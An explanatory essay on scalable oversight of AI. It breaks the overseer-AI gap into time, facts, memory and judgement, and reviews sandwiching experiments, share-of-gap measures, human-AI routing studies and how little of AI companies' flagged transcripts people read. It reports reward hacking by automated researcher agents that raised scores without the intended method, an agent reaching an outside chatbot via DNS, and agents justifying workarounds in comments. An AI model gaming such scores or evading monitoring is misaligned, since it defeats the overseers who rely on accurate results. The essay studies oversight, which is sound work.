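# How much of the gap between human overseers and AI systems tools can close

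## What the gap consists of and why it matters which part is which

A human overseer checks what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and decides whether it is correct and acceptable before anyone relies on it. An engineer who approves a program written by an AI agent is an overseer, as is a paid rater who marks a chatbot's answers. The job gets harder as the systems improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

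The gap is the difference in accuracy on an oversight task between an unaided overseer and a stated reference, such as the AI system alone or a panel of experts. If a reviewer working alone decides 70 of 100 cases correctly and a panel of experts decides 90 correctly, the gap to the panel is 20 percentage points. The size of the gap doesn't show what caused it. The reviewer may have run out of time, or may have had enough time but misread the evidence.

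### A million-line change

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and approves it or sends it back. AI agents now write whole changes, some of them enormous. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes deciding whether to accept one that added just over a million lines. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Over 11 days in May 2026, copies of Anthropic's Claude model, running about 64 at a time, translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so the account comes from an interested party. But it is unusually specific about what went wrong, and the mistakes show four different things a reviewer can run short of.

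The most obvious part of the gap is throughput, the number of cases an overseer can examine with a given level of care in the time available. The definition includes care because overseers could otherwise double their throughput by skimming. Microsoft, in its *Reviewer Guidance*, tells reviewers to read every changed line and to take breaks when the changes are many or complex. At an assumed ten lines a minute, one pass over the Bun change would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. At their peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

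A reviewer can also lack facts. One of the new files closed a connection to another process by calling libuv, a library that handles input and output. The code compiled and looked plausible. But libuv's close function returns before it has finished, and the new code immediately released memory that the function was still using. A reviewer who doesn't know this about libuv has to look it up to see the fault. Search means finding the facts or passages that bear on a case, and not all of them are in a manual. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' changes amounted to guidance, including explanations of a project's own conventions and context. A search engine can retrieve this information only if somebody has written it down.

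Other faults are visible only to someone who connects distant parts of the change. Bun keeps a list of file names in blocks of storage, and the original code gave each block 2,048 places. The translating agent wrote 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase of the work would supply the proper value, but no later phase did. The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit it. The old code and the comment contained everything a reviewer needed to find the fault, but the reviewer had to remember the comment and notice that the value was never supplied. Memory is how much material an overseer can hold in mind and relate at once. *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of ten experienced reviewers, describes them building a mental model of each change by extending what they already understood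 about the whole system. The largest change in that study was 34,520 lines, about a thirtieth the size of Bun's.

Even when a reviewer has read everything, looked everything up and forgotten nothing, somebody still has to decide whether the design is acceptable. That takes judgement, which means deciding what the evidence shows, what to check and what matters when no agreed procedure settles it. Sumner, for example, had the agents write Rust that closely mirrors the old Zig, and left making it look like ordinary Rust for later. Engineers who knew the old code could therefore read the new code, but this approach also left about 4% of it in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer, not the compiler, has to guarantee that the program handles memory correctly. Bun's tests all passed, but that doesn't show whether the trade-off was a good one.

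Google divides its code reviews along a similar line. One engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase then decides whether the change belongs there, considering, for example, how hard it will be to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Even reading the code takes judgement, because Google's guidelines leave each reviewer to decide which code to examine most closely.

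Judgement can sometimes be turned into procedure. When Sumner noticed agents writing long comments to excuse their workarounds, the remedy was to instruct the AI reviewers to always reject a workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. This gave software a rule for a decision that had depended on an experienced engineer's taste.

The four shortages are not independent of one another. Given enough time, a reviewer can look up every library call and keep written notes in place of memory, so a lack of facts or memory can look like a lack of time. Looking things up also depends on judgement, because nobody looks up libuv's close function without first suspecting it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues divide the problem differently in *AI alignment is a human problem*, which lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. Their "limited attention and throughput" corresponds to time, and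 "expertise-limited verification" covers missing facts and some missing judgement. The other three (biased judgement, contested values, and limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise) all fall under judgement as defined here, which suggests that judgement may be several abilities. Their list has no separate entry for memory.

### What counts as a tool

A tool is anything that helps the overseer decide, such as a search engine, a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument) or an AI assistant. Sumner's two main tools were Bun's test suite, which made more than a million individual checks on each operating system, and reviews of each piece of work by at least two other copies of Claude. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

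AI assistants need a finer description than this because one assistant can do several jobs at once. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) split an AI fact-checker's output into search, evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence, so they could show human raters some parts and withhold others. The libuv fault shows why this separation is useful. An assistant might show the reviewer the passage of documentation which states that the memory stays in use after the call. That helps with search, but the reviewer still has to work out what the passage means for this code. If the assistant instead says that the file should not be accepted, the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. Checking the verdict saves no time if it requires redoing the analysis, but accepting it unchecked leaves the decision to the AI.

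The distinction also affects how to interpret a result. Reviewers who become more accurate after seeing passages have made better use of evidence, but those who improve after seeing verdicts may only be copying an assistant that is more accurate than they are, in which case they would copy its mistakes just as readily. The two kinds of help often arrive together. For example, the AI reviewer that caught the libuv fault explained how the library behaves and identified the error in the code in the same message.

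### Why the diagnosis matters

Each shortage calls for a different remedy, and the remedies do not substitute for one another very well.

Where the shortage is of time, money and software will help. At an assumed $100 an hour, reading the whole Bun change would cost about $168,000, close to the $165,000 that Sumner says the AI usage for it cost. A company could pay for that if it thought the reading worthwhile. Forty-two reviewers could finish in a week, but none of them would have the whole change in mind, so paying for a faster reading would make the memory problem worse.

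A shortage of expertise calls for hiring or training. Google, for instance, requires a separate approval that code meets the standards of the language it is written in, and only engineers who have completed the company's training in that language can give it. A good search tool may replace some of this training where the missing expertise is recorded facts. It seems less likely to replace training in how to recognise a bad design.

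If overseers lack the judgement a task requires, it may be best not to delegate it, or to delegate a version that somebody can judge. Sumner did something like this with a line-by-line translation, which leaves much less to decide than a fresh design because a reviewer can compare the new code with the old. Sumner also tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448, and eventually read much of the code personally while checking that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The merged change still contained 19 regressions, where something that had worked before no longer did. The team has since fixed all of them.

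Misdiagnosing the gap is harmful in either direction. If an organisation gives faster reading tools to people who cannot tell a sound design from an unsound one, they will approve more designs a day but judge them no better. The opposite mistake is to withhold a task from AI because people think it needs human wisdom, when a few hundred more hours of reviewing would have made it safe. Sumner estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, and thinks Bun would never have attempted it that way.

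### Sandwiching

Finding out which shortage is at work requires a setting where overseers fall short and someone else can judge by how much. The standard design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra proposed choosing a task at which an AI model is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, better than one and worse than the other, and then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to get the same performance out of it. Cotra expected them to need a mixture of models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, ways of splitting a problem among many people, simpler explanations of what the model is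 doing, and better training for the human workers.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol. The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight technique under test, and may not use any help from the experts, including material written beforehand. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts take part only after this, scoring the result against the model's performance under their own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle. The protocol bans expert help because the non-experts stand in for humanity at a later date, when AI systems may exceed every available expert. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt without correction from experts.

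For their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used exam questions, many of which call for specialised knowledge. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants were therefore short of facts on the exam questions and short of time on the stories, which they could otherwise have managed well.

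A reader commenting on Cotra's original post had suggested much the same method, withholding time or relevant facts from people who can do the task. This helps to tell the shortages apart, because the experimenter created the shortage and so knows which one is present. Judgement is harder to withhold than time or facts. Another commenter compared the non-expert to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but no law, the model to a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants, and the expert to an owner who also knows the law. The commenter observed that people have faced this problem for centuries, and that the owner who knows the law would still usually get the better contract.

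Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, with users who cannot fully specify or check what they want built, and measures success by how far supervision by non-experts falls short of supervision by experts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) set out to establish a more robust baseline than the one in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Sandwiching requires experts who can check the results, so it cannot directly confirm Cotra's hope that techniques that work while experts can still check them will keep working once models move slightly past the experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks already beyond any single expert by estimating an AI system's performance from the weaker, partial labels that people can still supply.

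### Three answers

One view is that the gap is mostly a shortage of time. On this view, a competent person could understand almost any single thing an AI system does, given long enough, but there are too many such things and each takes too long. Many software developers agree. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often say agents now produce code faster than people can review it.

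Others hold that part of the gap is judgement that no tool supplies. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue this about fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for a good answer. On the hardest of these tasks, they say, a person's approval does not show that the answer is correct.

The remaining position is that AI can supply the judgement as well. Some of the developers whose views Agarwal and colleagues collected would hand code review entirely to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies the idea to AI safety research, but limits its claim to problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure.

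## Measuring the gap and the share each tool closes

These three views differ partly on how much of the gap closes on a given job when the overseer has tools. An experimenter can measure this for one job at a time, but not for oversight in general.

### From a set of cases to a share

The job has to be a fixed set of cases, each with a right answer that comes from neither the overseer nor the AI. Good sets are hard to find. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) considered more than forty benchmarks for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* and ended up with eight datasets. They required answer keys to be at least 90% accurate. They also excluded tasks on which an AI model already scored 70% or more, because an AI that is nearly always right leaves an overseer almost nothing to correct.

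The experimenter also chooses the reference. In sandwiching, the reference is the experts' evaluation, which Bowman and colleagues treat as an upper limit on how good the supervision can be.

Unaided overseers and the AI then answer the same cases separately. The size of the gap depends on whether an overseer is one person or a group that votes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. A single rater was right 43.5% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 49.9%, and the AI 68.9%. Voting closed a quarter of the gap between one rater and the AI without any tool, so the number of voters has to stay the same throughout. Shi and colleagues discovered this when older ratings got into their unaided condition. On one dataset, about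 seven people were voting on each question without help and about three with it, which reversed the apparent effect of the help until the researchers removed the older ratings.

The next step is to test the tools, singly and together. Each condition needs different people, since nobody can judge a case unaided after seeing it with help, and the tools should be assigned at random. How the answers are processed needs checking too. On another dataset, Shi and colleagues' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because people had typed them in unexpected formats, but only 0.08% in one of the aided conditions, where the interface limited what people could type. That difference accounted for most of the tool's apparent benefit on that dataset.

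The calculation itself is short:

share closed = (aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (reference accuracy − unaided accuracy)

The residual is the reference accuracy minus the accuracy with all the tools combined. The ratio comes from research on training AI models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on answers from weak ones and called the ratio "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. When they trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks.

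The same arithmetic applies to human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. The judges' accuracy was 60% without help and 88% after following a debate between two AI models that had the story. People who could read the story had scored 89% in earlier research, so the debate closed 28 of 29 points, or 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they regard 89% as a minimum. If the true figure is 100%, the same 28 points are 70% of the gap.

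The ratio also becomes unstable when the gap is small, and it is meaningless when the reference scores below the unaided party. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), for example, reports 89.4% accuracy for the weak model on one test and 89.1% for the supposedly stronger one. The accuracies should therefore always appear beside the share.

### Adding tools in a different order

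Suppose unaided overseers decide 60% of cases correctly and the reference is 90%. Extra time raises their accuracy to 66%, a search tool to 70%, and the two together to 82%. Using both tools closes 22 of the 30 points, or 73%, and leaves a residual of 8. But the credit due to each tool depends on which one the experimenter adds first.

| Order | Points credited to search | Points credited to time |
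|---|---|---|
| Search, then time | 10 | 12 |
| Time, then search | 16 | 6 |
| Average of both orders | 13 | 9 |

Separately, the tools add 10 and 6 points, but together they add 22, which is 6 more than the sum. They add more together because searching takes time, and a hurried overseer may not read what the search returns.

Financial analysts have the same problem when two forecasts differ because of several inputs, the case that *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with. Every order of changing the inputs accounts for the whole difference, but each order divides it up differently. Averaging over all the orders keeps the total and removes the dependence on any one of them. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes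 that the averaging began as a rule of thumb and that the link to Shapley's work gives it a foundation in stated principles. Splitting each joint effect equally among the factors that produce it gives the same numbers more quickly. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) explains why the two methods are equivalent. In the example, each tool gets 3 of the 6 joint points, which again makes 13 for search and 9 for time.

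The averages assign credit fairly but are a poor guide to what to buy. An organisation that buys only the search tool will gain 10 points, not the average of 13, while one that already gives its overseers plenty of time will gain 16 from the tool. Anyone planning to use the results therefore needs all four accuracies.

Getting them takes many test conditions, because each extra tool doubles the number. Four tools make 16 combinations and 24 possible orders. A smaller design tests each tool alone, all of them together, and the full set with each tool removed in turn. For four tools that takes ten conditions, including the unaided one, and shows what each tool adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Every condition also needs many cases. On a set of 58 questions in Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters scored 37.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 50%. A 6-point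 effect, like that of extra time in the example, would be very hard to detect with so few questions.

These two tools leave 8 points of the gap open. Those points could reflect a lack of judgement, or a third tool might close them.

### When the reference is the AI itself

A high share closed shows that accuracy rose, but not how it rose. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher, and were scored with Burns and colleagues' ratio. They reached 0.97 on a set of chat tasks, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. On other tasks, some entries raised the score without using the teacher. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model always to choose it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues,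 reports that on a coding task a copy identified which AI model had written each program and which models' programs were more often right. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries of this kind.

When the reference is the AI's own accuracy, human overseers can close the gap even more simply by copying its answers, mistakes included. If the AI is right on 90% of cases and the unaided overseer on 60%, an overseer who copies every answer scores 90% and closes the whole gap, but the decisions are the same as they would be without an overseer.

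An overseer can improve on the AI's answers only in cases where the AI is wrong. The correction rate is the share of those cases that the overseer gets right. An overseer who always copies the AI has a correction rate of zero, even if their overall accuracy is high.

Cases fall into four groups: both the human and the AI are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. The share where only the human is right equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the correction rate, and these are the AI mistakes a human could fix. The share where only the AI is right measures the harm of always taking the human's answer.

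Routing means choosing case by case whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either of them had it, so its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases where only the human is right. It would beat the better of the two by the share where only the human is right or the share where only the AI is right, whichever is smaller, so it would gain nothing if either share were zero.

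Researchers who study human reliance on AI use a related measure that requires recording a person's answer both before and after showing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a version called relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. This identifies the individual decisions that the advice changed from right to wrong. It doesn't suit a tool that people use from the start, because they have no first answer to record. The correction rate works for such a tool, but only a comparison with unaided people can show whether the tool changed it. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because the count includes agreement with both good and bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect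 and to act on the difference.

### Raters and Claude Sonnet on 3,957 questions

Shi and colleagues provide the largest set of these measurements on safety-related tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, with three people answering each question in each of three conditions. They recruited the raters through the site Prolific and did not select them for expertise in the subjects. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The study used the majority answer from each group of three.

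Unaided human groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, so the gap was only 2.8 points. But they were often right on different questions. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of them (about 500 questions), and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A perfect router, which would send each question to whichever would get it right, would have scored 78.0%.

In a second condition, Shi and colleagues gave the raters a shortlist of up to three candidate answers to each question, written by Sonnet with a short reason for each. The raters saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. Shi and colleagues report the accuracies and correction rates, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those.

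| Percentage of all questions | Unaided | With shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the humans right | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Human accuracy | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Perfect router's accuracy | 78.0 | 72.4 |

With the shortlist, human accuracy barely changed, but humans corrected Sonnet less often. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and the share of these errors that humans corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They corrected about 280 answers (7.1% of all questions) instead of 500, which lowered their overall accuracy by 5.6 points. On the questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which added about 4.8 points overall and offset most of that loss.

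One question shows how this could happen. A user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders fitted the user's demographic group, and the AI picked one that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI replied that it had no information. The answer key counts this reply as deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. The shortlist offered both verdicts, with a reason for calling the reply truthful, and two of the three aided raters chose "truthful". This was fairly typical of the deception dataset. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the reasons it wrote may have persuaded them.

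The third condition divided each question into subtasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered the parts it was confident about, left the rest to the rater and combined the results for the rater to review. This raised human accuracy to 64.5%. Gemini alone scored about 63.4%, so the humans closed more than 200% of a gap of less than one point. This is a small case of synergy, where human and AI together do better than either alone. On the held-out test questions, the lead over Gemini was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Sonnet alone still scored higher than the humans working with Gemini.

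Yet the correction rate fell here as well, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Humans had corrected Gemini on 13.2% of all questions, and with the subtask method they did so on about 8.0%. Their final answers were more accurate than Gemini's alone because they wrongly overrode it on fewer questions, about 6.9%. For an organisation that accepts the human's final answer, the subtask method improved accuracy. But the accuracy of a perfect router would fall from 76.6% to about 71.4%, so an organisation with a good way of choosing between the human's answer and Gemini's would have been better off leaving its raters unaided. On one dataset of cultural knowledge, Gemini completed 96% of the subtasks, and most raters had nothing to fill in.

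The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of 120 questions, drawn from law and medicine, about when to treat groups of people differently. Unaided raters did badly on these and Sonnet did well, so raters gained by following the AI. The shortlist lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, but Sonnet wrote the shortlists without access to a search engine, so this result may not apply to shortlists backed by search. Both methods lowered accuracy on detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, the kind of case an overseer is mainly there to catch. Unaided humans were right 89.7% of the time on these, against 81.2% with the shortlist and 84.9% with subtasks.

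Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned. Differences between participants could therefore explain some of the difference between conditions. They also tested each method with only one AI model, so it is unclear how much of the contrast between the shortlist and the subtasks is due to Sonnet and Gemini. The fall in corrections looks more solid than that contrast, since it occurred with both methods and also appears in individual raters' answers. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, showing raters its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically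 significant.

### How much of the ceiling is real

The 12.7% depends on which tasks Shi and colleagues chose. Humans can't correct more mistakes than the AI makes, and the researchers deliberately left out tasks where it made few. They rejected one test of finding hidden flaws in code because the screening model scored 95.8%, which leaves at most 4.2% for anyone to correct. The figure also depends on the accuracy of the answer keys. If up to a tenth of the answers in a key may be wrong, some apparent corrections could be cases where the AI was right and the humans made the same mistake as the key.

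Luck also inflates the ceiling. On a yes-or-no question that the AI gets wrong, a coin toss is right half the time. On the deception test, Sonnet scored 46.6%, and a perfect router choosing between Sonnet and the unaided humans would have scored 61.5%. A perfect router choosing between Sonnet and a coin would have scored about 73%, even though the coin adds no information. A correction rate on yes-or-no questions should therefore be compared with 50%, not with zero. Shi and colleagues also find that humans complement Sonnet better than Gemini does. On the test questions, a perfect router would reach 79.1% with Sonnet and the humans but only 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. Some of that advantage may come from human guesses that happened to be right where Sonnet was wrong.

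Luck can't explain all of it, because some of the disagreements are lopsided. On one group of household tasks, humans correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while the reverse happened only twice. This was partly because the humans were more cautious, since they also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet correctly accepted. But across safe and unsafe requests, the humans were right in 49 of the 66 disagreements.

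### Choosing between the human and the AI

Using these corrections requires knowing when to trust the human. Shi and colleagues tried three rules based on confidence. The first chose whichever side was more confident, the second chose the human when the AI's confidence fell below a set level, and the third used both sides' confidence to predict which was more likely to be right. The team measured the AI's confidence in several ways, such as asking it directly or checking how often five separate answers agreed.

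Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. Even this overstates routing's performance, because it uses the rule that scored best on the test questions for each combination. The best pooled result for Sonnet and unaided humans was 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect router. Xu and colleagues had earlier gained 0.4 of a possible 8.9 points.

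The AI's stated confidence was a weak guide to whether its answer was right. Between a right and a wrong answer, stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the most useful corrections were on questions where the AI was consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, the rule that compared confidence missed 39 human corrections of Sonnet because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed and ties went to the AI. Another rule never chose the human over Gemini, so it missed all 418 available corrections. Shi and colleagues also had an AI model choose between human and AI from the question alone, following patterns from Xu and colleagues' study. On average, this did no better than using the AI by itself, so those patterns apparently did not carry over to the new tasks.

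Routing between AI models has a similar problem. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods and finds that many of them reach about the same accuracy, far below that of a perfect router. Extra training data, larger models and further training added only 1.24 points on average. Part of the shortfall comes from the comparison itself. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) points out that a perfect router picks its answer in hindsight, while an ordinary router chooses a model before seeing the answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that a router's failure is evidence only against the signals and methods tested, not proof that the task is impossible. It also argues that a perfect router's high accuracy shows only that the right answers exist somewhere in the pool.

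Assistance and routing can also work against each other. A router already takes the AI's answer on most questions, so it gains little when aided raters agree with the AI more often, and it loses the corrections they no longer make. After routing by confidence, answers from individual raters with the shortlist were still 7.2 points less accurate than those from unaided raters on the questions Sonnet got wrong. The loss with subtasks was 1.7 points, with an interval that includes zero, but those raters were also more confident, so the router chose them more often. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the human's judgement before showing any advice, or showing evidence without a verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They want both ideas tested on questions where the AI is confident and wrong, since a router that relies on confidence may never send those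 to a human.

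## Giving overseers more time and getting through more cases

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that overseers are mainly short of time. People discussing scalable oversight usually imagine a very powerful AI system whose actions are too subtle for humans to understand. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sees the central problem as the time needed to review a great many actions that humans could understand.

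### A budget for every action

Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of reviewers' time a month, and its AI agents take 100,000 actions that need review. That leaves six minutes per action, so reviewers will miss a flaw that takes a competent engineer two hours to find. If a tool cuts the two hours to five minutes, the engineer can find the flaw in the time available without any new expertise. Shlegeris sees this as the main purpose of oversight techniques, which is to get better oversight from the same amount of human time, or equally good oversight from less.

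As the discussion under the essay explains, the argument only requires overseers to know how good the AI's solution to a problem is, not what the best solution is. To review a code change, they need to understand the relevant parts of the program, the tests the AI added and what the change was supposed to do.

Shlegeris is discussing the first AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous, which may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that overseers would miss a dangerous action by such a system if they could spend the whole project's budget on examining it, but very plausible that they would miss it with an ordinary budget for one action.

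The argument does not apply to actions so subtle that examining one would take more resources than the whole project. It makes no practical difference whether people could understand such an action in principle. The essay does not estimate how common these actions are, so its view of the early systems is a forecast. It also assumes that more time leads to more understanding. But more time with the Bun rewrite, for example, would not by itself have settled whether its unsafe code was acceptable.

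The budget per action can also change. Developers use overseers' verdicts as labels for training AI models, and if larger models learn more from each label, a developer might do best to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each. Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this possibility. Collecting fewer labels would help less with monitoring agents at work, because the number of actions depends on how much the agents do, not on how many labels a developer chooses to buy.

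Even with a generous budget, overseers may complete too few reviews (a throughput problem) or complete them too late (a latency problem). Late reviews delay agents that have to wait for approval, and they make training less effective when a model learns from feedback as it goes. Adding reviewers increases throughput almost without limit, but it reduces latency only if cases are waiting in a queue, because a case that takes one person an hour to understand still takes an hour however many reviewers there are.

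### How little people read at AI companies

People at the leading AI companies already read almost none of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and, according to the company's *Risk Report* (2026), people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, of which people read at most one in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 records of internal coding agents' work went forward for review.

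Reading 50 transcripts at an assumed 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours, about a third of a working week. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 25,000 hours, a week's work for 625 full-time reviewers. At $100 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for code review, those reviewers would cost $130 million a year. Reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take at least 312,500 reviewers and cost $65 billion a year.

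The budget argument therefore applies well to the flagged transcripts, since a large AI company could pay people to read all of them if it thought that worthwhile. No company could do the same for everything its agents produce, so people will depend on software to choose what they see. At Anthropic, the 100,000 flags also go through automated filtering and AI-written summarization before people read 50 of the transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. Many of the unread flags may be false alarms, in which case 625 reviewers would spend most of their time confirming that nothing was wrong.

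In the one incident for which Pistillo and colleagues give timings, most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing. An OpenAI agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. More reviewers could have saved at most the three minutes before the review began. A tool that explained the agent's behaviour would have helped if the reviewer spent those hours trying to understand it, but not if the reviewer spent them looking for someone with the authority to stop the run.

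How long a backlog lasts depends on staffing. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. At 15 minutes per flag, 32 full-time reviewers could clear them in a week. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity. That may be soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but it is far too late to stop an action in progress. Making agents wait for approval would solve this, but it would slow them down. Anthropic also reports that Claude sessions already spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a reason to require less input.

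### A tool that made reviewers faster and more accurate

Courts have a similar problem with default judgments, which are rulings for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt collection cases. Attorneys there spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. They found that the court should have denied 4% of them because of defects such as a debt too old to sue over, and should have awarded less money in 10%.

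A shortage of time could explain much of this. The research assistants who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000, the equivalent of two or three more attorneys. But the assistants also had detailed written guidelines, so the extra time may not explain everything they found.

Worledge and colleagues then built an AI assistant for the job. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation with quotations that link to the relevant page of the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

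Students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. Averaged over the study's seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, aided students 94% and the assistant alone 93%. The tool therefore closed a little under half of the gap between unaided students and perfect accuracy. It also closed the whole gap between unaided students and the assistant, and aided students did slightly better than the assistant alone, although that difference was not statistically significant.

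The gains were largest where a reviewer has to search pages of evidence for a particular fact. Students made 62% fewer errors on the debt's balance and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment, and they checked both about 30% faster. On the debt's chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, they were only 18% faster, and neither the time saved nor the gain in accuracy was statistically significant. This suggests the assistant saved time mainly by finding the evidence. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from following its recommendations, but students still caught most of its mistakes.

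The result is less certain for serious defects, which matter most. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Unaided students rejected eight of their 11, and aided students rejected nine. The evidence is better for cases where the plaintiff asked for too much money. Unaided students caught 11 of 18, and aided students caught 17. Court attorneys might benefit more or less than the students, since they have more experience but less than half as much time.

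### A tool that made reviewers only faster

Reviewing an AI agent's work usually means reading its trace, a record of the steps it took and its reasons for them. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of how people review traces, each with 12 participants. They used Magentic-UI, where an AI agent operates a web browser for the user.

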